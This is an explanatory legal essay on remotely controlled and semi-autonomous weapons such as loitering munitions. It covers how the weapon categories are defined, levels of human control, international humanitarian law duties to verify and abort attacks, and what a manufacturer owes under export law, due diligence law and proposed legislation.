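# A manufacturer's duties for remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons: human attack commands, monitoring, abort commands and lawful integration

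## What these weapons do by themselves, and what the law requires of an attack

With remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, a person decides whether to attack and a machine does part of the work of carrying out the attack. These weapons include armed drones, many guided missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target with an explosive charge). The person in charge may sit kilometres away, see the target only on a screen, and rely on software to find it, follow it or steer the weapon into it.

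International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and custom, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Apart from the treaties on mines, IHL has no separate rules for weapons that find or track targets by themselves, so the general rules on attacks apply. Applying them begins with establishing which steps of the attack a person performs and which the machine performs.

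### One attack, function by function

Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's military released footage in May 2022 of a Switchblade attacking a Russian tank crew on top of their tank. The Switchblade is a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment and is light enough for a soldier to carry. The operator watches through its camera as it attacks and can call off the strike if the situation changes. AeroVironment also makes a larger model for use against armour, the Switchblade 600, and its published features show more clearly which tasks a machine can take over from the operator. Suppose an operator sends one against the same tank.

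The weapon, or the person watching its video, first has to detect an object and then identify it. Janes, a publisher of defence information, lists automatic target recognition among the features of the Switchblade 600. This kind of software compares what the sensor picks up with a stored target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a tank, and marks a match. The software can therefore detect an object and do part of the identification by labelling it "tank", but the operator has to work out from the video, and from everything else known about the area, whether it is a Russian tank, still crewed and still in the fight.

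The operator chooses which vehicle to strike. According to the naval magazine Seapower, the loitering munition can stay in the air for an extended period while the operator decides when and what to attack. Once someone has marked the vehicle, the lock-on function keeps the weapon aimed at it as it moves.

The word "fire" is ambiguous for a loitering munition because launch and attack are separate steps. The munition may leave its tube before anyone has found a target. The important command comes later, when a person arms the warhead and commits the weapon to its dive. AeroVironment's announcement of the model, published in ASDNews as *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), describes a required "man-in-the-loop arming sequence" that confirms the target. The machine then guides the weapon onto the locked target, but the operator can still abort the attack with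 a "wave-off" function and resume it with a "recommit" function.

So in this attack a person selects the target, fires and aborts, the machine tracks and guides, and both take part in detection and identification. Armed forces often describe the same sequence as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which has no separate step for calling off an attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use this sequence to argue that it matters which steps are autonomous, as well as how much autonomy there is. On their account, software that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer concerns than software that finds the target and then leaves a person to track it.

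### Four categories and their borders

A remotely controlled weapon lets a person choose and attack targets from a distance. A Switchblade is only a remotely controlled weapon when its operator steers it by hand all the way to the tank. With the lock-on function running, it is also a semi-autonomous weapon, which means that, once activated, it engages only targets or specific target groups that a person has selected, though it may find, track or home in on them by itself. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) quotes this definition from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If a person watches it do so and can stop it, it is a supervised autonomous weapon.

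An autonomous weapon is still autonomous when a person supervises it. The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, explain that a person may still be able to intervene, but by default the system needs no human input to select a target or apply force to it. If the weapon has found a possible target and the operator does nothing, a supervised autonomous weapon attacks, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon does not.

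The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting and strengthening IHL, draws the line between autonomous and other weapons in much the same place. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The definition covers mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Autonomy only in navigation, or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets, is not enough to meet it. The Switchblade 600 in the example is therefore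 not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because it is locked on to a tank that its operator has picked.

The definition applies to functions, however, and one product can have several sets of functions, so the ICRC speaks of weapons that "have modes" that work autonomously. Two Israel Aerospace Industries products show the difference such a mode makes. According to Defense Mirror's *Precision in the Skies*, the Harpy searches a designated area for targets, identifies them by their frequency and carries out the strike autonomously, while a person can supervise the Harop remotely and abort its mission. Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. Both can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

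The difference between two products here could also exist between two settings on one weapon. An imaginary munition, for example, has software that compares camera images with stored profiles. In its first setting, it draws a box around a match and waits for the operator's command. In the second, it draws the same box, counts down ten seconds and dives unless the operator objects. In the third, it dives without showing anyone a box. The airframe, camera, warhead and recognition software are the same throughout, but the weapon is semi-autonomous in the first setting, supervised autonomous in the second and autonomous without supervision in the third. The setting can also be changed in flight. Lundgren and Wood mention armed drones on a reconnaissance-only flight whose human overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" after they have found enemy positions.

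The American definitions do not clearly classify a munition delivered with its search mode switched off. They define a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" what a person has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself. The munition arguably meets the first definition because of its intended use and the second because of its capability. It is safer to classify each mode separately and to treat a dormant search mode as part of the weapon.

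The phrase "specific target groups" is also hard to apply. Three tanks that an operator has seen at a crossroads are plainly a specific group, and a weapon that homes on them after the operator chooses them remains semi-autonomous. "All tanks in this valley" is a target profile limited to an area, and a weapon that searches the valley for anything matching that profile is no longer semi-autonomous, because it selects its own targets. A column that the operator saw an hour ago falls between these cases, since it may have split up or mixed with other traffic. No published definition specifies how old an operator's selection may be.

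Writers and governments also disagree about how to define the categories. Boutin treats semi-autonomous weapons as a sub-type of autonomous weapons with more human control. The British defence ministry used to reserve "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood criticise that definition as unhelpfully narrow, and the ministry has since softened it. In 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one but adds loss of life as a criterion. Lundgren and Wood object that this is still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people too. They would also insert the words "if properly functioning" so that a weapon does not leave its category, and escape the rules for it, by breaking down,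 which is a sensible qualification for any rule about design.

### Five levels of human control

Categories based on who selects the target don't measure how well the person does it. An operator who studies a street for ten minutes and one who presses "approve" within two seconds may both be using a semi-autonomous weapon. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey proposed a finer scale of five levels, which he took from research on how people supervise machines. He was writing as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on the subject. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, kept the five levels with small changes and reached milder conclusions about some of them.

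| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal | Required by default |
| 2 | Software lists targets; a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Required by default |
| 3 | Software selects a target; a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible for targets fixed in advance, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
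| 4 | Software selects a target; a person can veto or override | Unacceptable | Possible for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

Sharkey's verdicts rest on a distinction between deliberate and automatic reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is slow, takes attention and breaks down under stress. Automatic reasoning is quick, but it suppresses doubt and tends to accept whatever is suggested. At level 3 the software has already made a suggestion, and it is easiest for the operator to agree. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Even at level 2, operators are drawn to the top entry in a ranked list. At level 4, where Sharkey's version gives the person only a limited time to veto, the attack goes ahead unless someone objects.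 Sharkey considers that a reversal of the legal presumption that protects civilians in cases of doubt.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply, in effect, that one standard for every weapon is too strict. When a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, there are only seconds to act and rarely civilians in its path, so human supervision with an override may be enough. The exceptions they propose would need international agreement. They treat loitering, swarming and learned behaviour as reasons to insist on levels 1 and 2, so their scheme gives little leniency to a loitering munition.

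Both scales are non-binding proposals, but they show a gap in the official vocabulary. Level 3 fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon only if approving the software's choice counts as selecting the target, and a state can easily say that it does. AeroVironment's phrase for its arming sequence, "positive target confirmation", could describe an operator who found the tank unaided (level 1) or one who accepted a tank that the software had picked out (level 3).

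### What the law requires of the attack

The legal rules apply to attacks and do not use these levels. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. A dive by a loitering munition is an attack whatever the software did beforehand. Its lawfulness depends on four sets of duties.

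Distinction, the oldest and most basic rule, requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a farm truck qualifies only while soldiers are using it for a military purpose. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. The crew on the tank in the 2022 footage were combatants, so on those facts alone the strike raises no obvious problem of distinction.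 That would have changed within seconds if a crew member had raised both hands. The ICRC warns that the movements of a soldier surrendering and of one shouldering a weapon may look alike to a sensor.

An attack must also be directed at a "specific military objective", or it is indiscriminate. Bruun and colleagues found disagreement about how specific the objective has to be when a weapon works from a target profile. Some argue that a class of targets is enough, others that the rule requires one particular target. The dispute hardly matters for a weapon locked on to a chosen tank, but if the weapon is in search mode, the lawfulness of the attack may depend on which view is right.

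As a modest hypothetical example, a munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for half an hour and scans a strip 500 metres wide covers 25 square kilometres. An operator who locks on to one tank has to assess that tank and its surroundings, but one who activates the search mode has to assess everything in that area that could trigger a strike during the half hour, including civilian vehicles that have not yet arrived. The ICRC says expressly that users must make sure every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. In its view the attack begins at activation, because no human judgement is available after that, though it acknowledges that others date the start differently.

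Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target may harm civilians, but only within limits. The rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test compares the harm the attacker could foresee with the advantage the attacker hoped to gain at the time of the decision, so a strike that kills nobody may still have been unlawful to launch. An attack on a tank can be proportionate in an open field but disproportionate beside a full apartment block, even with the same munition. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* reports that the ICRC's survey of state practice found wide support for the principle but no more guidance than the treaties give on how to strike the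 balance. Recognition software that labels a target "tank, 94 per cent" does not help with that judgement.

Precautions make the other two rules effective in practice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) explains that verification requires commanders to use the best means reasonably available to them and to look for more information when in doubt, but stresses that it does not guarantee a correct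 result.

What is feasible therefore depends partly on the equipment. Quéguiner argues that a state need not buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use them if it owns them and can practically do so. Quéguiner concedes that most legal writers reject a duty to use the most precise weapon. The ICRC takes a similar view to Quéguiner's, saying that the duty of precaution may in some circumstances oblige a commander to prefer a weapon that permits rapid intervention over one that does not.

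### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) continues to apply after the decision to attack. It requires cancelling or suspending an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that the law gives it special protection, as it does a hospital, or that the expected civilian harm would be out of proportion to the military advantage. Failing to act on facts that never became apparent does not breach this duty, so the quality of the operator's information about the target has direct legal significance.

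Quéguiner gives two examples from the 1999 air war over Yugoslavia. On 14 April, NATO had already attacked what it took for a military convoy when planners began to doubt that it was one, because Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled all further attacks after receiving a report of military and civilian vehicles together. Quéguiner adds that this does not excuse the first strikes if the doubts should have arisen earlier. The second example, which NATO described at a briefing on 18 April, is closer to the use of a loitering munition. A pilot who had already released a guided weapon at a radar site noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods. The duty still applied after launch, and the pilot could meet it because the weapon still took commands.

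It is less clear who owes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack than who owes the other duties, because the subparagraph does not specify anyone. Quéguiner reads it as binding planners and, above all, every member of the armed forces who learns something new while carrying out the attack. ICRC's *Precautions in attack* likewise lists cancellation among the general duties and reserves verification and the choice of weapon for those who plan or decide on an attack. The United Kingdom accepted a narrower version. Its statement, reproduced in ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, limits the duty to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack".

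Some commentators would also not require individual pilots and tank drivers to judge proportionality in a large coordinated operation, because only the planners can see the military advantage of the whole operation. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that a tank driver who has orders to fire on a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it must at least pause and ask for confirmation. The operator of a loitering munition has a live view of the target, and so is in much the same position. A soldier who carries, launches and guides the weapon alone may also plan and decide upon the attack, and would then have all these duties.

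| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | 1 and 7 | Parties to the conflict, through their forces |
| Make no indiscriminate attack | Article 51(4) | 11 to 13 | Parties to the conflict, through their forces |
| Launch no disproportionate attack | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 | Parties to the conflict; those who plan or decide |
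| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Those who plan or decide |
| Choose means that minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Those who plan or decide |
| Cancel or suspend | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | Planners, commanders and operators; on the British reading, only those able to do it |

The customary rules, numbered here as in the ICRC's study, matter most for states outside the treaty. One of these is the United States, AeroVironment's home state, which signed Additional Protocol I in December 1977 but decided in 1986 not to ratify it. In 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that the treaty was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", although according to ILA American Branch (2015) the main American worry was that it might give non-state groups the privileges of regular soldiers. Customary law still requires American forces to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality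 and precautions.

Custom and treaty differ slightly on cancellation. The treaty text is unconditional, while the ICRC states the customary duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC's version and the British statement both have an awkward result for a weapon that accepts no commands after launch. An operator who sees a school bus enter the frame might not breach the duty to cancel, because there is no practical means of stopping the attack. The legal question is then whether the commander should have chosen that weapon. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself justify omitting a precaution that another available weapon would have made feasible. If a munition with a working abort was at hand and suited to the task, a commander who chose one without it may have broken the rule on means and methods before the bus appeared.

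## Whether international law binds the manufacturer

A commander can choose only among the weapons that companies have built. Engineers decide whether a munition will accept commands after launch, often years before anyone fires it. IHL's rules on attacks address the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, but IHL has no comparable rules for the people who design the weapon.

As a rule, IHL does not bind a company that only makes weapons. It affects the company indirectly, through duties that states must pass on in national law. There are also business standards that no court can enforce as such, and proposals for new law.

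### Who has to obey IHL

IHL binds states, organised armed groups and soldiers, and also other people whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict. The ICRC's *Business and International Humanitarian Law* (2006), a brochure for company managers, lists direct support for one side in a battle as clearly such an activity. A linked activity can take place far from the battlefield, and the manager need not intend to help either side. But a manager who embezzles money in a country at war normally breaks only ordinary criminal law. According to the brochure, it is sometimes hard to tell whether an activity is closely linked to the conflict.

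The brochure applied this test to "business enterprises" as well as their staff. The ICRC replaced the brochure in 2024 and announced the new version in a post with the Australian and French Red Cross societies, *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024). Under the post's more cautious wording, IHL directly binds individuals whose activities are "sufficiently connected" to a conflict, and these can include company personnel, "depending on what they do". Companies can also face legal liability, but mostly under national law.

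A company that sends loitering munitions to a front every week might struggle to deny a close link to the conflict. But its factory staff could not carry out most of the duties that apply to an attack. An engineer writing tracking software cannot verify a target that nobody has found yet, or weigh harm to civilians against military advantage when both are unknown. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, found that neither IHL, human rights law nor international criminal law had rules defining a company's responsibility for harm from the weapons it makes.

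A few IHL treaties prohibit states from developing, making or transferring particular weapons, such as anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons, and require them to prohibit companies from doing the same. No such treaty covers remotely controlled or semi-autonomous weapons as a class.

Staff who work in the field are in a different legal position from staff at the factory. A manufacturer might, for example, send a technician to a brigade that uses its munitions. Replacing batteries at a depot is general support, but loading the target profile for tomorrow's attack, or taking the controls when the operator gets into difficulty, is part of a particular attack. A technician who does either is forbidden to direct the munition at an ambulance, just as a soldier is.

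The technician may also become a lawful target by taking a direct part in hostilities, which the brochure describes as acts intended, by their nature and purpose, to cause actual harm to the enemy's personnel or equipment. Helping to plan a military operation counts, while supplying food does not. Repair work close to the front falls between the two. Factory workers remain civilians, but a munitions factory is a military objective if a party to the conflict uses its output, so the workers are at risk if it is attacked. A manufacturer can avoid many of these problems by making sure its field staff do not handle target data or operate the controls.

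### What states must do about makers and exports

Article 1, common to all four Geneva Conventions, obliges states to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. According to the ICRC, states must ensure that businesses under their authority respect IHL, including by passing and enforcing national laws.

A state's legal duty can in practice determine a weapon's design. Saxon cites the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, under which an anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring. The treaty addresses states, but a navy that uses these mines can comply only if the manufacturer has built them to become harmless in this way. No comparable treaty provision requires a loitering munition to have an abort function.

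Common Article 1 also limits arms exports. In *Impact of arms transfers on human rights* (2025), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) reads it as requiring states to prohibit a transfer when they can expect the recipient to use the weapons in violation of IHL. A state breaches this duty by allowing the transfer, whether or not a violation follows. In an October 2024 resolution, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's Council of Delegates (2024) recalled that even states outside the Arms Trade Treaty must ensure respect for IHL when they decide on transfers. The United States is one of these states, as it has not ratified this treaty either.

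Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not rule out an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether someone could use the weapons to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law, and to refuse the export if the risk is "overriding". Both articles cover parts and components, so they can affect a supplier of seekers or guidance units as well as the company that assembles the munition.

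States use different thresholds for refusing an arms export licence. The EU's Common Position on arms exports requires member states to refuse one where there is a "clear risk" of use in serious violations of IHL, and the Council of the EU's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) shows that governments were still working under it that year. OHCHR reported in January 2025 that the test in US policy was whether violations were "more probable than not", and that successive US governments had adopted their criteria as unenforceable policy commitments. It also criticised open licences, which remain valid for years without periodic review, and agreements under which a manufacturer has its weapon produced abroad and effectively loses control over use and re-export.

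Within the EU, suppliers can move some military products between member states under general transfer licences, without applying for each shipment. *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law*, a commentary by the campaign group The Good Lobby, objects that recent legislation has extended these licences and made it harder for states to trace where components for drones and autonomous systems end up. A supplier that relies on such a licence has less reason to assume that a government has examined the end use.

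Export law binds the manufacturer through national legislation. A company that needs a licence must apply for one, answer the authority's questions and keep to any conditions. The authority mainly assesses the recipient, so two munitions bound for the same army could receive the same licence even if the abort command works reliably on one and freezes on the other. In principle, an authority could treat the faulty abort command as part of the risk under Article 7, but the treaty does not require a technical examination of the controls.

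### Standards written for business

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. Companies should avoid infringing human rights and deal with harm in which they are involved. In armed conflict, they should also respect the standards of IHL. This responsibility applies in every sector and does not depend on what the state does. The Principles are soft law, so they set expected conduct without creating a legal duty.

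To meet the expectation, a company should practise human rights due diligence, which means assessing actual and potential harm, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works and reporting on it. None of the UN documents applies these steps to targeting software, but doing so is not hard. Before selling a lock-on function, the manufacturer would assess whether the tracker could jump from a tank to a bus passing in front of it. If so, it would change the software or restrict its use, then look for the same fault in reports from the field and tell its customers.

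The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a body of independent experts, applied the Principles to weapons in August 2022. Its information note, *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, covers everyone from researchers and component makers to the firms that integrate and maintain weapons, and expressly includes work on lethal autonomous weapons. The Working Group asks companies to always conduct due diligence, whatever the state decides about an export licence, and to do more during armed conflict. The effort should match the company's place in the supply chain and its risk of causing or contributing to abuse, so a firm that writes target recognition software would need to do more than one that makes screws.

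In practice, companies have done much less than this. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that some companies checked their suppliers for forced labour but hardly any examined how customers used their products. A review cited by OHCHR found that the policies of six major arms manufacturers often referred to human rights but did not mention IHL. Of the 15 largest makers of small arms, only one had a policy that included human rights, and that policy assigned the primary responsibility for protecting them to local governments.

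One case suggests that a company's own checks can be effective. A Brazilian manufacturer exported firearms that ended up with parties to the conflict in Yemen, despite an arms embargo. The UN's panel of experts on Yemen concluded that due diligence would have revealed suspicious features of the purchase and could have stopped the shipment. Because the case concerns checks on a buyer, it is weaker evidence that due diligence would uncover a flaw in an operator's display, which would require engineers as well as compliance staff.

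### National due diligence laws and the exemption for arms

Some states have turned parts of these standards into binding law. In 2022 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote that the French, German and Norwegian due diligence laws "clearly apply to the arms sector", though it noted that whether the French law applies depends on a company's size and revenue. In January 2025 OHCHR still regarded such laws as exceptional, naming France and Norway as examples.

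The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 was meant to apply the duty to large companies generally. It requires them to look for harm to human rights in their own operations, subsidiaries and parts of their supply and distribution chains, and to prevent or end it. But OHCHR points out that the 2024 text leaves out the distribution, transport and storage of products under export control, including weapons and munitions. A missile maker might therefore have to investigate forced labour at a battery supplier but not the shipment of its missiles to a war.

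The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) narrowed the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in February 2026. Sustainability Reports gives the new thresholds as more than 5,000 employees and a net turnover above €1.5 billion. A drone start-up with 400 employees is far below them, however dangerous its product. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) notes that the core obligation to conduct due diligence survived. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). A directive obliges companies only through national law, so in late 2026 an arms manufacturer has to look to the statutes already in force where it operates.

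### Saxon's argument from environmental law

Export law regulates where a weapon goes, and the due diligence statutes mainly cover how companies and their partners behave. Saxon, writing about autonomous weapons, tries to derive duties about how the weapon works. He starts from the state.

Saxon argues that the UN Charter requires states to protect human dignity, which for him includes people's capacity to develop their own judgement. Autonomous weapons may act too quickly for anyone to reflect on decisions that involve complex values, such as proportionality. Over time this harms the dignity of the people who operate them, even if the weapons comply with IHL. A state can therefore breach its duty unintentionally, by failing to take the reasonable preventive and precautionary measures expected of a well-run government. Saxon admits that this due diligence standard is a weaker basis for responsibility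 than a plain breach of a rule, because it leaves states more room to argue.

Saxon finds traces of the standard in past disputes over weapons. In the *Alabama* case of 1872, arbitrators held that Britain had failed to prevent the building and arming of a warship for the Confederacy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for deaths on British warships because it had not warned them of a minefield. His third example, which concerns design, is an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, for which the United States agreed in 1996 to pay Iran nearly $132 million. The ship's Aegis defence system had worked as intended, but its console did not show whether the approaching aircraft was climbing or descending, which contributed to the crew's belief that it was a military aircraft.

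Some of these precedents support him better than others. The first concerned a neutral state's duty to keep a warship from a belligerent, and the second concerned a failure to warn. The Iranian case shows how a poor interface can contribute to an unlawful or mistaken attack, but it ended in a settlement, which creates no rule about interfaces.

Saxon uses environmental law to fill the gap. Its preventive principle obliges a state to act before an activity under the state's control causes significant harm, especially in another state. The state must make its best efforts to prevent harm, with greater efforts for riskier activities, but need not guarantee that none occurs. Saxon classes new autonomous weapons as "ultra-hazardous" because nobody has had the chance to discover all their dangers. The International Court of Justice has recognised that states have a general duty to ensure that activities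 under their control respect the environment beyond their borders. Saxon thinks it would be absurd not to extend a similar duty of due diligence to sophisticated weapons.

For weapons, the preventive principle first calls for a thorough legal review. Saxon argues that the duty must also include "constant monitoring", because a complex weapon is a set of systems that may interact in ways their inventors did not foresee. The monitoring would check that the components work together properly and that the interfaces between people and machines work effectively in the field.

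Testing components separately would not be enough. Suppose a new video encoder delays the operator's picture by 0.4 seconds and a new radio adds another 0.4 seconds. Each meets its own limit of 0.5 seconds, but together they delay the picture by 0.8 seconds. A munition diving at 50 metres a second would be 40 metres closer to the target than the operator sees. Someone has to measure the delay on the complete weapon, and measure it again when units replace radios or update software.

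Under the precautionary principle, a state may not postpone measures against a serious threat just because scientists have not yet proved the danger. Saxon's example is *Tatar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned a gold mine that used sodium cyanide. Nobody had proved that the cyanide caused the illnesses at issue, but the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania still had to assess the risk and take appropriate measures. By analogy, a government could not wait for a series of bad strikes to prove that an interface misleads its operators.

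Saxon lists seven due diligence duties for states, which he describes as non-exhaustive:

1. Ensure that autonomous weapons for armed conflict permit human involvement in complex value judgements, including proportionality and the choice of means and methods.
2. Ensure the same for weapons used in law enforcement, where the judgements concern whether lethal force is absolutely necessary and proportionate.
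3. Make it a crime to design, make, buy, trade or use autonomous weapons without a "co-active design", one that permits this human involvement.
4. Make it a crime to design, make, buy, program or use such weapons in violation of international law, whether intentionally or recklessly.
5. Require more transparency, including legal reviews. Designers, manufacturers and procurement officers would have to record fully their decisions on whether the weapon can comply with international law.
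6. Require every autonomous weapon to be able to record the decisions that commanders make before and during the use of force.
7. Prohibit transfers to states and other actors that cannot or will not use the weapons lawfully.

He then wants national legislation to apply these measures to manufacturers and exporters. The preventive principle should also oblige them, within each country, to ensure that their products "function as designed". (A separate proposal, based on the principle that the polluter pays, would make the main contractor pay for the damage.)

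"Function as designed" is a low standard, since Aegis, his own example, met it. A better model for manufacturers is the broader duty he places on states to monitor whether the interface works in the field, because that duty covers a display that works as its designers intended but still misleads the crew.

The argument also needs some adjustment for semi-autonomous weapons, because calling them ultra-hazardous is less convincing when a person selects each target. But the case for monitoring interfaces is at least as strong, because the lawfulness of the attack depends heavily on what that person can see and do through the interface.

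### Objections to the analogy

The most obvious objection to Saxon's proposals is that they are not existing law for manufacturers. He acknowledges that the UN Guiding Principles create no legal duties and that the exact legal status of the precautionary principle is uncertain, and he presents his proposals as analogies. A deeper difficulty is that a weapon, unlike pollution, which is an unwanted by-product, is meant to cause damage, and IHL permits much of that damage. The duty therefore has to concern unlawful or unintended harm, because a general duty to prevent harm would make no sense for a missile.

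With that correction the proposal still works, because it does not depend on an existing international rule that binds companies. A parliament can require manufacturers to monitor their weapons, just as it requires them to obtain export licences. Common Article 1 gives the state a more direct reason to legislate than environmental law does, because it already concerns respect for IHL. But it does not require the measures on Saxon's list, and a state could reasonably choose others.

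Manufacturers may answer that the state decides how to use a weapon. Many rely on the state's export approval in the same way. When UN experts asked one company about transfers to Israel, it called domestic law the decisive benchmark, according to OHCHR. Global Rights Compliance (2025), in a brief on the firearms industry, says companies should not "shield behind" state export controls. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights compares arms companies with pharmaceutical companies, which also need licences but have recognised a separate responsibility. It adds that government approval is a poor substitute for a company's own checks, since governments often have economic and diplomatic reasons to approve a sale.

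The objection is right about decisions that only the armed forces make, such as where to use a munition, and even a state's legal review need not foresee every possible misuse. But the manufacturer decides, within the customer's requirements, what appears on the operator's screen, how long a command takes and what happens when the link fails. It can reasonably owe duties about those matters without taking on the commander's duties.

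Secrecy is a harder problem, because armed forces may classify footage, locations and logs, and the company that is supposed to monitor its weapon may never learn how it performed. Notes from a 2022 event of the Forum on the Arms Trade advise exporters to gather open-source information and stay in regular contact with the client. Training, maintenance and repair after the sale also give a manufacturer some access. A manufacturer can learn in these ways that an army keeps hitting civilian vehicles, but it will seldom learn that the picture froze for two seconds before each strike, which only the weapon's logs may show.

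Under Saxon's analogy, the duty to monitor falls first on the state, which offers part of an answer. The state holds the data and can check them without publishing anything. It could then give the manufacturer technical details such as timings, software versions and fault codes, while withholding the place and the target. If the state refuses, the manufacturer can fairly say that it could not have known of a fault visible only in the state's logs. It cannot say this about faults revealed by its own tests, repair workshops or other customers.

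### Possible duties and their legal status

| Possible duty | Who would owe it | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey IHL in activities closely linked to a conflict | Company staff; also the company, on the ICRC's 2006 wording | IHL | Binding law |
| Do not produce banned weapons, such as anti-personnel mines | States in the treaties; manufacturers through national law | Weapons treaties | Binding law where the treaty applies |
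| Ensure that businesses respect IHL | States | Common Article 1 | Binding law |
| Refuse exports with an overriding risk of serious violations | States in the treaty | Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | Binding law |
| Obtain an export licence where required and keep to its conditions | Manufacturers and exporters | National export law | Binding law |
| Conduct due diligence under a general statute | Companies within its scope | National laws, such as the French and Norwegian ones | Binding law; the EU directive needs national legislation by July 2028 |
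| Examine how customers may use a weapon, whatever the export licence | Manufacturers and suppliers | UN Guiding Principles; UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights | Soft law |
| Monitor components and interfaces in the field | States; manufacturers if national law extends the duty | Saxon | Proposal |
| Record design decisions that affect lawful use | Designers, manufacturers and procurement officers | Saxon | Proposal |
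| Design autonomous weapons to permit human value judgements and record commanders' decisions | States; manufacturers through national law | Saxon | Proposal |

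## The written requirements a manufacturer must meet

The most detailed rules on how a weapon should work come from the ministries that buy weapons. These rules bind the ministry's own staff, who turn them into a specification. A company that signs a contract to meet the specification must then supply a weapon with, for example, a display that a trained soldier can read. Negotiators in Geneva have spent years on an international text with similar requirements but have not yet produced a binding result.

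### The American directive

The US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), applies to the department's offices and commands when they design, buy, test, field or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It is policy and binds a manufacturer only as far as a contract repeats it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions needed an update. Sari (2026) still cites the 2023 wording.

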